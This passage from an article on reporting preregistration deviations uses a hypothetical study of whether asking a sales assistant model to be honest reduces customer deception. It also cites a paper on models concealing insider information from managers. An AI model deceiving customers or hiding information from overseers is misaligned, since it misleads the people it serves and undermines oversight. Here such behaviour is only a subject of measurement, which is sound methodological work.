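Suppose the sales team runs a follow-up to see whether a request for honesty reduces deception. The system prompt now includes the sales target in both arms, and in the treatment arm it also asks the model, in one sentence, to be honest with customers. Each arm has 200 new scenarios, and the plan again excludes empty outputs and specifies a two-sided test at the 0.05 level.

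In the control arm, the grader labels 60 of the 200 answers "deceptive", and none are empty. In the treatment arm, 42 are deceptive, 138 are honest and 20 are empty. The team could treat the 20 empty answers in three ways:

| Treatment of empty answers | Deceptive, treatment arm | Deceptive, control arm | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them (registered) | 42 of 180 (23.3%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | −1.46 | 0.14 |
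| Count them as not deceptive | 42 of 200 (21%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | −2.06 | 0.039 |
| Count them as deceptive | 62 of 200 (31%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.22 | 0.83 |

In the middle row, 102 of the 400 answers are deceptive, so the pooled share is 0.255 and

z = (0.21 − 0.30) / √[0.255 × 0.745 × (1/200 + 1/200)] = −0.09 / 0.0436 = −2.06

The estimated effect of the honesty sentence therefore ranges from a reduction of 9 percentage points to an increase of 1 point. The significant result is also fragile, because counting even one of the 20 empty answers as deceptive raises p to 0.052.

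Each rule suits a different question. Someone who wants to know how many customers the assistant misleads should count an empty answer as not deceptive. If a filter had removed the text because it was deceptive, counting it as deceptive would better describe the model. Excluding empty answers makes sense if they are random failures, which is unlikely here. If random failures were equally likely in both arms, the chance that all 20 would fall in the treatment arm would be 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. The added sentence, or something else that differed between the arms, almost certainly caused them. The excluded scenarios may well be the ones where the model would otherwise have lied.

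The team has a reasonable argument against its own plan, but suppose the analyst first made it after seeing every label and the p-value of 0.14. Nothing forced the change, it changes the conclusion, and the team can still run the registered analysis. The result with p = 0.14 therefore remains the confirmatory one, and it does not support a difference. The result with p = 0.039 is exploratory, although it gives the team a good reason to run a new study with a better rule. *IatroBench* replaced an exclusion rule in a similar way when it gave empty outputs the worst score.

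The team might offer to correct for having had a choice of three analyses. A Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of choices, which raises 0.039 to 0.117. This is the same as comparing the original p-value with 0.05 / 3, or 0.0167. If the honesty sentence has no effect, each analysis gives a p-value below that threshold at most 1.67% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three does is at most 5%, however much data they share.

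That guarantee covers only the choices the team counted. The team could also have sampled the 20 scenarios again or sent all the answers to a second grader. Two graders and three rules for empty answers make six possible analyses, and multiplying 0.039 by six gives 0.234. The count must also include analyses the team would have run only if the data had been different, so the team may not know the full number. The factor of three is correct only if those three rules were the only choices available. The plan could have ensured this by listing them as the only rules allowed and fixing everything else. A team that chooses the count afterwards can weaken the correction by choosing a smaller number.

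### Severity and validity

The registered result is confirmatory, but it may still answer the question poorly. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, judges a departure by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the inference. Severity is the probability that a test would have found a claim false if it were false. Validity concerns whether the result supports the conclusion the researchers draw from it. A departure can lower or raise severity, and it can make the inference more valid.

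Lakens sorts the reasons for deviating into five categories. Each has a counterpart in language-model experiments:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The host withdraws the model |
| Error in the plan | The answer key contains a wrong answer |
| Missing information | The plan has no rule for unreadable answers |
| Violation of an untested assumption | The planned test assumes that scores vary equally in both arms, and they don't |
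| Falsification of an auxiliary hypothesis | The study relies on the grader to recognise deception, and the grader misses it |

An auxiliary hypothesis is a claim that a study depends on without setting out to test it.

The categories help a team explain why it made a change, but they don't show whether the results influenced it. Two teams may each find a wrong answer key, one during a routine check before the first run and the other while looking for mistakes after a disappointing result. Both would enter "error in the plan", and only the exposure field would show the difference.

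In *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, Rubin (2025) uses Lakens's example of a departure that improves a test. A researcher registers Student's t-test, which compares two averages and assumes that the scores vary equally in both groups. The data turn out to violate that assumption, so the researcher switches to Welch's t-test, which does not require it.

The benefit of switching from Student's test to Welch's depends on the study. Suppose one arm has 150 answers and the other has 50, and the standard deviation of the scores is twice as large in the smaller arm. If there is no true difference, Student's test gives a false positive about 15% of the time. Welch's test stays close to 5%, so switching makes the test considerably more severe. If the larger arm has the more variable scores instead, Student's test gives a false positive less than 1% of the time.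 Switching then raises the risk to the intended 5%, but it also makes a real difference easier to detect.

This way of judging departures comes from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Preregistration* (2024), a post on her blog Error Statistics, she argues that severity determines whether data support a claim found by searching through them. Her example comes from the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers photographed stars near the Sun to test Einstein's prediction that gravity bends light. One set of images was blurred, and the astronomers traced the problem to a telescope mirror that the Sun's heat had distorted. They formed this explanation after examining the images, then tested it on the same images. Mayo holds that the explanation still passed a severe test, because it would probably have failed if it had been false.

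In a later post, *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, she adds the case of searching a DNA database for a match to a crime-scene sample. The search both picks out the suspect and supplies the evidence against that person, yet a match can still be convincing if false matches are rare enough. For example, suppose the database holds a million profiles and the culprit's is not among them. If each profile has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, the search produces a false match about 0.1% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, the search produces at least one 63% of the time, so a match is much weaker evidence.

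Researchers can defend some changes made after seeing the results with evidence that something went wrong in the experiment. Fadli and colleagues excluded a retrained model's results after seeing its scores, but its predictions barely differed from the original model's, which would be very unlikely if the retraining had worked. The case for an exclusion is weaker when the only evidence is that the result looked wrong.

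*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* goes further, arguing that a deviation can save researchers from a flawed procedure that strict adherence would lock them into. It concludes that neither preregistration nor deviation has much bearing on whether a p-value is sound. This is true mathematically, since Student's test in the example above has the same false-positive rate whether or not anyone registered it. But readers also need to know how a team arrived at a test, and without a plan or a log they usually can't find out.

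### Rubin's objection

Lakens justifies preregistration by saying that it lets other researchers evaluate how severely a test could have challenged a claim. Rubin replies that it cannot do so if researchers may change the plan in response to their sample. His argument has five steps:

1. In Mayo's account, severity depends on the error rate of the whole test procedure, which means how often it would go wrong if researchers repeated it with many new samples.
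2. Researchers who treat their plan as "a plan, not a prison" would make different changes in different samples. They might use Student's test in one sample and Welch's in another.
3. Each possible change adds another test to the procedure, which raises its false-positive rate above the stated 5%.
4. Nobody can list all these changes in advance, because they respond to problems that nobody foresaw. The number of tests, k, is therefore unknown, and so is the error rate, 1 − 0.95^k.
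5. Without the error rate, nobody can judge the severity. Readers are then no better off than they would be with an unregistered study.

Rubin assumes that researchers make each change for a good reason and would make it whether or not it helped their hypothesis, so he is not accusing anyone of p-hacking. His argument also applies to studies with no deviations. If the team would have changed the plan in response to another sample, the procedure already contained those extra tests.

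Evidence suggests that researchers treat preregistered plans as adjustable. In one survey of psychology, 59% of preregistered studies had at least one deviation. The figure was 93% in another psychology survey, 84% in neuroscience and 87% in trials of exercise for people with cancer. The 93% comes from *Comparing dream to reality*, which found deviations in 25 of 27 studies. That paper also points out that following a deficient plan to the letter would be bad statistical judgement.

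Rubin therefore sees a trade-off. Forbidding all changes fixes the error rate, but in some samples researchers will have to use a test whose assumptions fail. If they allow changes, they can fit the test to the sample, but its error rate becomes unknown. Mayo's account requires both valid assumptions and controlled errors, so either choice weakens the claim to severity. Rubin thinks a fixed plan is better suited to factory quality control, where people know their process well, than to research.

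He makes a separate argument about the philosopher Karl Popper, who defined severity differently. Popper compared the probability of the evidence e if both the hypothesis h and the background knowledge b are true with its probability given the background knowledge alone:

severity = p(e | h, b) / p(e | b)

The formula has no term for how the researcher found the evidence or when they thought of the hypothesis. Rubin concludes that preregistration cannot help anyone evaluate this kind of severity, and that critics should instead ask whether the prediction was surprising and whether an accepted rival theory predicted something else. Those are good questions, but they don't help a reader choose between p = 0.14 and p = 0.039 in the honesty experiment, because both figures test the same hypothesis on the same 400 answers. The dispute is about how to turn those answers into evidence.

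### How far the objection reaches

According to Rubin, Lakens answers that other researchers can examine which alternative analyses were plausible and defensible, and what results they give. In the honesty experiment, this check would produce the table of three p-values and show that the conclusion depends on the rule for empty answers. Rubin objects that the check covers only the sample the team collected, while the error rate also depends on what the team would have done with other samples.

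A stronger reply starts from step 3. The formula 1 − 0.95^k applies to a team that runs k independent tests and claims success if any of them is significant. A team that uses the data to choose one test, and then runs only that test, has a different error rate. If A and B are the two possible choices, the rate is

P(A) × P(false positive | A) + P(B) × P(false positive | B)

Suppose a team checks how much the scores vary before comparing the averages, then uses Student's test in the 80% of samples where the variation looks equal and Welch's test in the other 20%. If each test gives a false positive in 5% of the samples where the team uses it, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 5% = 5%. The total stays at 5% with more branches as long as each branch has that rate, so having many good reasons to change a test doesn't in itself inflate the error rate.

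The reply depends on the 5% rate holding within each branch, and it may not. If a team checks for unequal variation only after Student's test gives a nonsignificant result, the samples it then analyzes with Welch's test are no longer typical. Mayo and the statistician David Cox discuss a researcher who planned to relate y to x but relates their logarithms instead. They say the p-value needs no correction if the researcher switched because the new relation was closer to a straight line, but it does if the researcher ran both analyses and kept the more significant one. Rubin asks what happens when the new relation is both straighter and more significant, since the answer then seems to depend on the researcher's private intentions. An exposure field in the log can help here, because if the researcher logged the switch before computing either p-value, significance cannot have been the reason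 for it.

Mayo has also proposed that researchers base the error rate on the experiment they actually ran, which would leave out the test they abandoned. Rubin answers that repeating the revised experiment would bring new surprises, so the same problem would arise again. This is a fair point about long-run error rates, but Mayo says in her later post that she objects to misleading searches through data mainly because they do a poor job, in the case at hand, of telling real effects from spurious ones. Readers can assess this directly for the switch to Welch's test, because they know how the test behaves when variation is unequal and can check the log for whether the team had already seen the result when it chose the test.

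The objection does not apply to many departures. Rubin limits it to changes prompted by the sample, which excludes cases where a host withdraws a model for commercial reasons. It also does not apply to changes made under contingency rules, because the plan lists the possible paths and researchers can calculate or simulate the combined error rate. A new analysis does no harm if the team reports it next to the registered one and bases the confirmatory claim only on the registered one. In the honesty experiment, the team could try fifty ways of handling empty answers without changing the false-positive rate of the test it registered.

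The objection still applies when something unexpected in the sample leads a team to replace the registered analysis and treat the new result as confirmatory. It is strongest when the registered analysis is no longer valid and several replacements are available. The sales team is nearly in this position, since its exclusion rule looks wrong once all the empty answers turn up in one arm. Nobody can calculate how often a team in that position would get a false positive, and Rubin is right that having a plan doesn't make this possible.

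The plan is still useful even though readers can't compute an exact error rate. Without a plan, readers of the honesty experiment might see only 21% against 30%, with p = 0.039. With the plan and the log, they also know that the team had intended to exclude the empty answers, that excluding them gives p = 0.14, and that the team changed the rule after seeing that result. From this they can tell that the error rate is above 5%. Rubin assumes in the fifth step that readers can either calculate severity or know nothing about it, but most judgements about evidence fall between those extremes.

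### D001 and automatic downgrading

Some teams avoid these judgements by fixing the consequence of every deviation in advance. This can be too strict. The plan for the fourth study of *What Does a Harness Repair?* makes every claim descriptive if the record contains any deviation, however minor.

The study is about machine learning in general, not safety. Its researchers used an automated search to write better instructions for two small models that answer yes-or-no and true-or-false questions. They tested how the results changed when one answer was much more common than the other in the examples that guide the search. With an 80:20 split instead of an even one, the share of rarer-answer cases that the models identified correctly was 12 to 18 percentage points lower. The estimated effect was in the same direction for both models on both tasks, and the interval excluded zero in three of the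 four combinations.

The researchers had promised to commit a list of request hashes at a set stage before the first replication call, but they did not do so. Some of the requests did not exist at that stage because the search had not yet written the instructions. The frozen code also had no step that prepared requests without sending them. The researchers disclosed the change in one addendum but wrote in a later one that the study had no deviations. They recorded the missing list as deviation D001 after Codex's review, less than four hours after the run finished.

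By the four questions, D001 is mild. The researchers had settled on the procedure before they had any replication or test results. Circumstances partly forced the deviation, since the researchers could not have hashed the missing instructions at the promised time, although they could have done so after the search. The deviation changed no request and none of the report's 8,426 numbers, and the registered analysis was available throughout. The study did lose some evidence for outsiders. Lists committed in advance would have made it easier to show that nobody had altered a request after seeing replication results, and readers now have to trust logs from the researchers' own machine.

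The plan's rule removed the labels even from the five claims that had met their criteria. Judging each claim separately would have allowed the labels to stay, with a note about the weaker evidence.

There is still a good case for the rule. Without it, people who know the results must decide whether a departure matters, and the results can influence their decision. The researchers had already concluded once that this departure didn't count, and their stake in the answer may have made them less likely to notice the problem. An automatic rule is also easy to check, because a reader only needs to know whether the record contains a deviation. The post about Reggie also argues that preregistration would no longer limit researchers' choices if they could change whatever they liked and keep the label by declaring the change afterwards.

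But the rule treats a late list of hashes as severely as a prompt rewritten to produce a significant result. It also discourages useful changes, because a team that discovers unequal variances between groups would lose the confirmatory label for all its claims if it switched to Welch's test, and so has a reason to keep the worse test. The rule also penalises teams that promise more. If the researchers had never offered to commit the hashes, readers would have had no more evidence than they have now, but all five claims would have kept their labels.

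The most serious drawback is that teams have an incentive not to log departures. A team that records a harmless departure is certain to lose the label, while a team that doesn't record it loses the label only if someone finds out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, staying silent has the lower expected loss unless the damage to the team's reputation from being found out is more than nine times as bad as losing the label.

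Even without such a rule, researchers are reluctant to disclose deviations. Of the 27 preregistered studies in *Comparing dream to reality*, only one fully disclosed its deviations. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of the researchers who had never preregistered a study worried that deviating would make their work less credible, and 17% of those who had preregistered reported that this had happened to them. The survey concerns psychologists and can't show how a penalty written into a plan would change their behaviour, but it suggests that many would expect disclosure to count against them.

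Other rules penalise honest teams less. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for a study of how Romanian adults view the use of AI in facial surgery, commits its researchers to a table that gives each planned decision, the change, the reason and the result of the original analysis. It has no automatic downgrading. Bronder's rule penalises concealment, because a silent deviation voids the study's gate (the criterion a result has to pass). A team can combine the two by keeping the registered result confirmatory when it logs a change promptly and downgrading every claim that depends on an unlogged change.

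Some decisions will still be close, and it helps if someone who has seen no results makes them early. In the harness study, the researchers wrote their addendum about the hashes before the searches, which ran for 53 hours. If an outside reviewer had called the new procedure a deviation at that point, the researchers could have written the missing code and committed the lists before the first replication call.

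## Reporting deviations in the paper

A working log is too long and too terse for most readers of a paper. Suppose the honesty experiment's log ends with twelve entries. One records a change in how empty answers were treated, which made a non-significant result significant. Three record changes that affected the data but not any conclusion, such as repeating some requests after a server failure. The other eight record details such as a renamed folder.

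The entry about empty answers belongs in the main text, next to the result it affects, because many readers will read only the main text. The three entries that involve the data can go in an appendix table with one row each. The remaining eight need to appear only in the full log, which the team should release with its data and code.

The team sorts these entries after it knows the results, and it may sort them badly. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the researchers did not at first count D001 as a deviation. If a team publishes only the entries it considers important, nobody else can question the sorting. The full log also preserves the exact times, names and hashes that a short disclosure leaves out. If an entry involves text that the team can't publish, such as a prompt that draws dangerous instructions out of a model, the team can keep that text in a separate file from the start and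 log only its hash, so that readers can still verify the whole chain.

The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* offers a web form for publicly recording deviations. Researchers fill in a deviation protocol, export it as a PDF, deposit it in the PsychArchives repository and link it to their preregistration. The link lets readers who find the preregistration first also find the deviations.

### A template from psychology

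Two psychologists, Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton, designed a table for reporting deviations in the paper itself. They had struggled both to report their own deviations and to find other people's when reviewing papers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan*. They had tried reporting their own in separate lists, footnotes, tables and remarks scattered through the text. They drew on this experience and on unpublished templates to draft the table, then revised it after comments from reviewers, colleagues and journal editors.

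Each deviation gets one row with these fields:

| Field | What the researchers enter |
|---|---|
| Number | A running number, so that readers can count the deviations |
| Type | One of ten: study design, inclusion or exclusion criteria, research questions, hypotheses, sample size, data preparation, variables, analysis, covariates, or criteria for drawing conclusions |
| Reason | One of six: an oversight in the plan, an error in collecting or documenting data, a plan that the data made impossible or inappropriate, new knowledge, a reviewer's or editor's suggestion, or a miscommunication among the authors |
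| Timing | One of five: before data collection, during it, after it but before access to the data, after access but before the registered results were known, or after they were known |
| Original wording | The relevant passage of the plan |
| Description | What the researchers did instead, and why |
| Reader impact | How the change may affect the results and what readers should make of them |

In a table row about one of their own studies, Willroth and Atherton report that they did not divide people's ages by ten as planned. They rate the impact as small because dividing by ten changes only the units. This impact statement is better than simply assuring readers that the impact is small, because any reader can confirm the reason.

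A second part of the table covers unregistered steps, which are decisions that the plan left open. In another study, the two planned to sort counties into three levels of rurality but did not specify whether to treat the levels as separate categories or as points on a scale. They ran the scale version first, then realised that they had meant to use categories. They report the category version in the text and note in a footnote that the scale version gave the same pattern of significant results. This was a choice between two analyses made after seeing results, though many researchers would leave it out because it contradicts nothing in the plan.

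A team that works with language models should adapt the form in two places. The form's six reasons don't cover a host withdrawing a model, so the team needs to add a reason for events outside its control. The timing field is also too coarse. Suppose one person has opened the data file only to check that it is complete, while another has noticed that all 20 empty answers are in the same arm. If neither has run the registered test, both would choose "after access but before the registered results were known". A separate exposure field, recording what each person had seen of the data, would let readers tell these cases apart.

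### What journal editors thought

Willroth and Atherton wrote to 170 editors at 16 psychology journals to ask how they treat deviations. Excluding incomplete or very fast responses left 34 editors. Willroth and Atherton had preregistered the survey and report no deviations from its plan.

The editors rated how deviations would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (a significant negative impact) to 5 (a significant positive one). The average was 3.3 when they imagined that the authors had disclosed and explained the deviations, and 1.3 when they imagined that someone had discovered undisclosed deviations during peer review. When the editors ranked seven factors that might affect their decision on a paper with deviations, the authors' transparency ranked first on average, ahead of the number of deviations and their effect on the conclusions.

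This is encouraging for a researcher who fears that a long disclosure will get a paper rejected, but the evidence is limited. Only a fifth of the invited editors are in the final sample, and they preregister 60% of their own research on average, so they may be more sympathetic than their colleagues. They also judged imaginary papers, and an editor who approves of disclosure in principle may still hesitate over a real paper with nine deviations.

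Researchers who don't report a deviation are also penalized only if someone notices it. The editors reported that they personally compared papers with their plans about 65% of the time. Just under a quarter said that their journal's guidelines explained how to report deviations, 9% said that reviewers were instructed to look for them, and 35% said that their journal had no formal mechanism. On average, the editors said they would probably support making the template compulsory.

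### The policy at *Psychological Science*

The journal *Psychological Science* began awarding badges for preregistered studies in 2014 and had given out 296 by the end of 2022. According to the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, an article could earn a badge no matter how vague its plan was. The journal has since dropped the badge and now requires authors to state which aspects of each study they preregistered, such as the hypotheses or the design, and whether they deviated from the plan. It strongly encourages them to include Willroth and Atherton's table in the supplementary material.

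Reviewers and editors then consider how much the deviations and unregistered steps increase the risk of bias. Simine Vazire, the editor-in-chief, says they will examine studies without a preregistration just as closely for choices that could have shaped the result. Otherwise, researchers could avoid scrutiny by not preregistering, an incentive that automatically downgrading studies for deviations leaves in place.

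The new statement covers each study separately, so it gives more information than a badge, which applied to a whole article. But the table is optional, and an author could meet the requirement by writing only "we made minor changes to the analysis". The policy will work only if reviewers ask for more detail when they see a sentence like that.

### Which result comes first

The registered result should come first whenever the team can still produce it. Many readers will remember or cite only one number, and the team could not have picked this one after seeing the data. If the team can't run the registered analysis, the paper should explain why at the point where the result would have appeared. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that the median paper had tested a model well behind the best one available. Their registered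 regression included author affiliation type and publication venue type. Their final dataset contained neither variable, so they ran the regression without them and disclosed the omission.

The as-run result should appear beside the registered one, in the same sentence or table and with the same level of detail. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this layout to report the effect of a software fault. The researchers measured how much a stored record of an old web page helps a language model answer a later question. In one follow-up run, a caching fault allowed some comparisons to share a baseline answer from a different set-up, so the researchers report every result with and without the affected cases. For complete pages, the gain in the share of correct answers is 0.37 with those cases and 0.35 without them, so the fault hardly matters. For shortened pages,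 the gain is 0.11 with them and 0.04 without them, and only the interval for 0.11 excludes zero. The researchers base no claim on the shortened pages. This run was exploratory, but the same layout would suit a registered and an as-run analysis.

A short phrase, such as "after seeing the registered result" or "before reading any answers", is enough to report what the researchers had seen when they decided to deviate. The phrase should appear in the results section as well as the appendix.

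Each claim needs its own label, confirmatory or exploratory, because readers who are told that a study was preregistered may assume this applies to every number in it.

Last, any material deviation belongs in the abstract. A deviation is material if it changes a claim's status or conclusion, or could change an estimate enough to affect how someone might use it. Gringras and Salahshoor report in their abstract that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, with a 95% interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. They used labels from two human coders to correct their software's classifications. Their plan called for an independent third reviewer to settle disagreements between the coders, but a language model directed by one of the coders did so instead. The effect of this change is unknown, but the estimate could depend on how the disagreements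 are settled. It is 50.2% with only one coder's labels and 58.6% with only the other's, and the higher figure lies outside the interval in the abstract. They give both numbers in their section on deviations. The broad finding that around half of the abstracts generalise in this way still holds, but someone who reads only the abstract would think the estimate more certain than it is.

### Disclosing the empty answers

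For the honesty experiment, the team adds fields for exposure, status and the log entry to Willroth and Atherton's template:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 1 |
| Type | Inclusion or exclusion criteria |
| Reason | The data made the plan inappropriate: all 20 empty answers were in the arm with the honesty request |
| Timing | After the registered result was known |
| Original wording | "The team excludes any output that contains no text apart from spaces and line breaks" |
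| Description | Kept the 20 empty answers and counted them as "not deceptive" |
| Exposure | The analyst had seen every label and the registered result before proposing the change |
| Reader impact | The estimated reduction grows from 6.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.2 to 15.5) to 9.0 (0.5 to 17.5), and p falls from 0.14 to 0.039 |
| Status | The registered result is confirmatory and does not support a difference. The as-run result is exploratory |
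| Log entry | Number 7, in the released log |

The clock times and the name of the person who approved the change stay in the log. The impact field contains both estimates, so readers don't have to rely on the team's opinion of whether the change was large.

The results section needs two sentences:

> The registered analysis excludes empty answers. In that analysis, the model deceived the customer in 42 of 180 answers (23.3%) with the honesty request and 60 of 200 (30.0%) without it, so the confirmatory test does not support a difference (p = 0.14). After seeing this result, we ran an exploratory analysis that counted the 20 empty answers, all in the arm with the request, as not deceptive. The rates were then 21.0% with the request and 30.0% without it (p = 0.039).

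With these counts, a reader can also work out the result if the empty answers count as deceptive, a figure the team has not mentioned. The reader could not do this without the phrase "all of them in the arm with the request".

The abstract can be shorter: "A request for honesty did not significantly reduce deception in the preregistered analysis (p = 0.14), although it did in an exploratory analysis that counted empty answers as not deceptive (p = 0.039)." If the team wrote only that the request "reduced deception (p = 0.039)", a careful appendix would not correct the impression this gave readers.

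### Four formats compared

Papers on AI differ widely in how much of this they let readers verify. For example, *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tests how well language models recommend flats to renters and mentions a preregistration only as an intention. The table compares its disclosure with three fuller ones.

| Paper | Form of disclosure | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
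|---|---|---|---|
| *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* | A table of material deviations in an appendix, and a full audit history in a public repository | Whether the table omits anything important from the history | The contents of discarded runs, which the repository leaves out |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | A section on the main deviations, and a register of smaller ones on request | The main deviations, against a public registration | That the remaining deviations are minor |
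| Yang and colleagues | A table of all nine registered analyses, including four with no recorded deviation | Whether any analysis in the released plans is missing from the table | When they wrote each plan, until they release the commit identifiers |
| Lo | A status note about an earlier version | The released code, prompts and results | That the rules described as pre-specified came before the data |

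The deception study has the most useful division, because both levels are public and each row of the short table gives the effect on interpretation. The table also includes a row for the one experiment with no material deviations, so readers can tell it wasn't forgotten. However, the table has no column for exposure, and one row seems inconsistent with the results section. That row covers an experiment on whether a model conceals insider information more often when its manager doesn't already know about it. An earlier analysis used only the scenarios in which concealment brought no financial gain or loss. According to the table, the wider comparison in the preregistration is now the primary one. Yet the results section gives differences of 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen "with the payoff held neutral", which appears to be the narrower analysis. Before submission, someone should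 check each row of a deviation table against the numbers in the text.

Yang and colleagues list every registered analysis in a table, so readers can notice if one is missing. A list of deviations alone would not reveal an analysis that had been dropped without comment. They also write "none recorded" instead of "none", which is more accurate because a log can miss deviations. Under the table, they explain the two deviations that bear on results. In one, the plan required a repeated measurement to match an earlier one in both sign and significance. The estimates were all close to zero and none was significant, but the signs flipped (from +0.004 to −0.004 in one case), so they report that the check failed on sign. They withhold the commit identifiers to preserve anonymity, although this version of the paper carries their names.

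Gringras and Salahshoor keep a timestamped register, but readers who want to see it must rely on the authors to reply, perhaps years later, and to send the original version. The authors say its contents had no meaningful effect on the analyses. That may well be right, but readers can't check this claim as they can check the deception study's table. The record of how the coders' disagreements were settled is also available only on request, although the authors promised in their plan to deposit it. They disclose this too. Uploading both files to the existing registration would solve the problem. If anything in them is confidential, publishing a hash of each file would at least make later changes detectable.

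Lo's status note describes a version dated 23 August 2026, before any results, as "written to be lodged as a pre-registration prior to data collection", but it does not record a filing or point to a registry. An intention to register gives readers no independent date for the plan, so they should treat the claim that the study's rules were specified in advance as the author's own account.

The date of a pre-specified rule matters more for some claims than for others. Lo reports that telling a model to rank flats by rent made no practical difference, because the effect fell within a pre-specified margin of $50 a month. The estimate was $3.48, with a 90% interval from −$11 to $18, so any margin above $18 would have led to the same conclusion and its date hardly matters. Timing matters more for another result. When renters mentioned a housing voucher, one model's recommendations came $27.60 a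 month closer to the cheapest suitable flats, and this difference survived a correction for multiple tests. Lo does not treat it as a finding, partly because a pre-specified rule discounts effects smaller than the variation between repeated runs. If Lo had chosen that rule after seeing the difference, the choice would have helped to produce the paper's conclusion that identity has almost no effect. A registry entry would have shown whether the rule came first. Lo does report the exception and suggests replicating it.

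### Evaluation Cards

Many safety-relevant results first appear on leaderboards, in company posts or in the documents released with a new model, where there may be no appendix for deviations. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for such results. Its reporting framework, based on a review of 52 papers, follows an evaluation from design to publication. It includes preregistration at the design stage and the protocol before the run. For the run itself, it has groups of items for logging, "mitigations & adaptations", and differences in analysis and between runs. An evaluator who followed the whole framework would record both the plan and many of the deviations from it.

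The working platform covers less because Reuel and colleagues include only items likely to leave a trace in published material. They rely on linked systems, such as preregistration registries, to record commitments made before a run, pilot runs and changes made during a run. They limited the platform this way because earlier reporting forms have not been widely adopted, and requiring fields that nobody can fill from published sources would repeat the problem. Evaluators don't have to complete every field for a card to be useful.

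Current reporting practice supports their caution. The platform covers 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, and 96.5% of its combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic setting needed for reproduction, such as the temperature or the maximum answer length. Evaluators who don't publish the temperature they used are unlikely to publish the one they planned to use.

A card can flag that two organisations ran the same benchmark with different settings, but it can't show that one of them changed its settings halfway through after seeing poor scores. A link to a registration would help only if the evaluator also keeps a deviation log there. Adding a field for the log's address would fit the platform's approach, because it would need only information the evaluator has already published.

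### When the list is too long

Complete disclosure can hide a serious problem among trivial ones. *Frontier Lag*'s section on deviations lists more than a dozen in running prose. One paragraph covers both the merging of twelve task categories into ten and a change in who settled the coders' disagreements, which has an unknown effect on a headline figure. A redefinition that affects no reported result gets more space than either change. Nothing suggests that this was deliberate, but a team that wanted to obscure a problem could use the same format.

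Sorting the deviations by their effect on the claims solves most of this problem. Those that change a conclusion or a claim's status come first, then those that change an estimate, then those that change nothing. In the honesty experiment, the empty answers would be in the first row, and a reader could stop after the fourth. A table sorted by experiment or by registered analysis is easier to compare with the plan, so a team that prefers that order can add a column for each deviation's effect on the claims.

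Sometimes a team cannot tell what effect a deviation had, for instance because the team changed a prompt and never ran the original wording. The paper should put such deviations near the top of the list and mark their effect as unknown. If they are listed at the bottom with the harmless ones, readers will assume that someone has checked that they were harmless too.

Small deviations can also add up. Three changes might each lower the rate of deception in one arm by one percentage point and look negligible in separate rows, but together they would lower it by about three points. A team with several such changes should therefore report one result with all of its registered choices, another with all of its as-run choices, and the effect of each change on its own.

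## Checking a deviation record for outcome-dependent choices

A table of deviations contains only the departures that the authors noticed and decided to report. A reviewer, who may be a journal referee or a colleague from another team, has to look for missing ones as well as judge whether the results influenced those in the table. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Compare the plan with the paper before reading the authors' list of deviations.
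2. Match every planned outcome to a reported result, and every reported result to the plan.
3. Place the log entries and the first exposure to results on one timeline.
4. Rerun the registered analysis on the saved outputs.
5. Compare the number of reported runs with request or billing records.

A reviewer can leave the authors' list of deviations until later, because a reviewer who starts with it tends to check the deviations it names and look less carefully for others. An honest list can still be incomplete. An outside review found deviation D001 in *What Does a Harness Repair?* after the researchers had written that their study had no deviations.

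### What authors leave out

For *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen and colleagues collected all 23 articles that earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017, which had 38 plans in total. They set aside four plans because they could not tell which document was final, and seven because the plans lacked a basic detail such as the sample size or the statistical model.

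Two raters independently compared each of the remaining 27 plans with its paper on six items: hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusion criteria, procedure and analysis. If a plan was vague but compatible with the paper, they recorded no deviation. Even with this lenient rule, only two studies had no deviations. One study disclosed all of its deviations, and nine did not fully disclose any of theirs. Undisclosed changes were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion criteria (12 studies), where a team can most easily change a p-value without collecting new data.

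Claesen and colleagues then showed their ratings to the papers' authors and changed 14 of the 162 after reading the replies. Eleven of those changes removed a finding of an undisclosed deviation, and three added one. Eight other ratings remained disputed. A reviewer should therefore ask the authors about a discrepancy before calling it a concealed deviation.

Many of the explanations were mundane. Some authors had followed a referee's suggestion or copied an error into the plan. Others thought a step such as removing duplicate IP addresses was too routine to mention. Claesen and colleagues stress that an undisclosed deviation is not evidence that researchers exploited their freedom to get a better result. They didn't measure how much each deviation mattered, so a sample of 81 children instead of 80 counts the same as a different statistical model.

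These were early adopters, and better forms might have helped later researchers. *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* tested a detailed form (PRP-QUANT). The 103 plans written with it left researchers less room for choice than 52 plans written with the OSF's form. But of the 19 published articles that the study could compare with their plans, 14 (74%) had undeclared deviations. With so few articles, the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 88%. A more specific plan also gives a reviewer more to check, so a high rate of detected deviations may partly reflect better plans.

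### Matching outcomes

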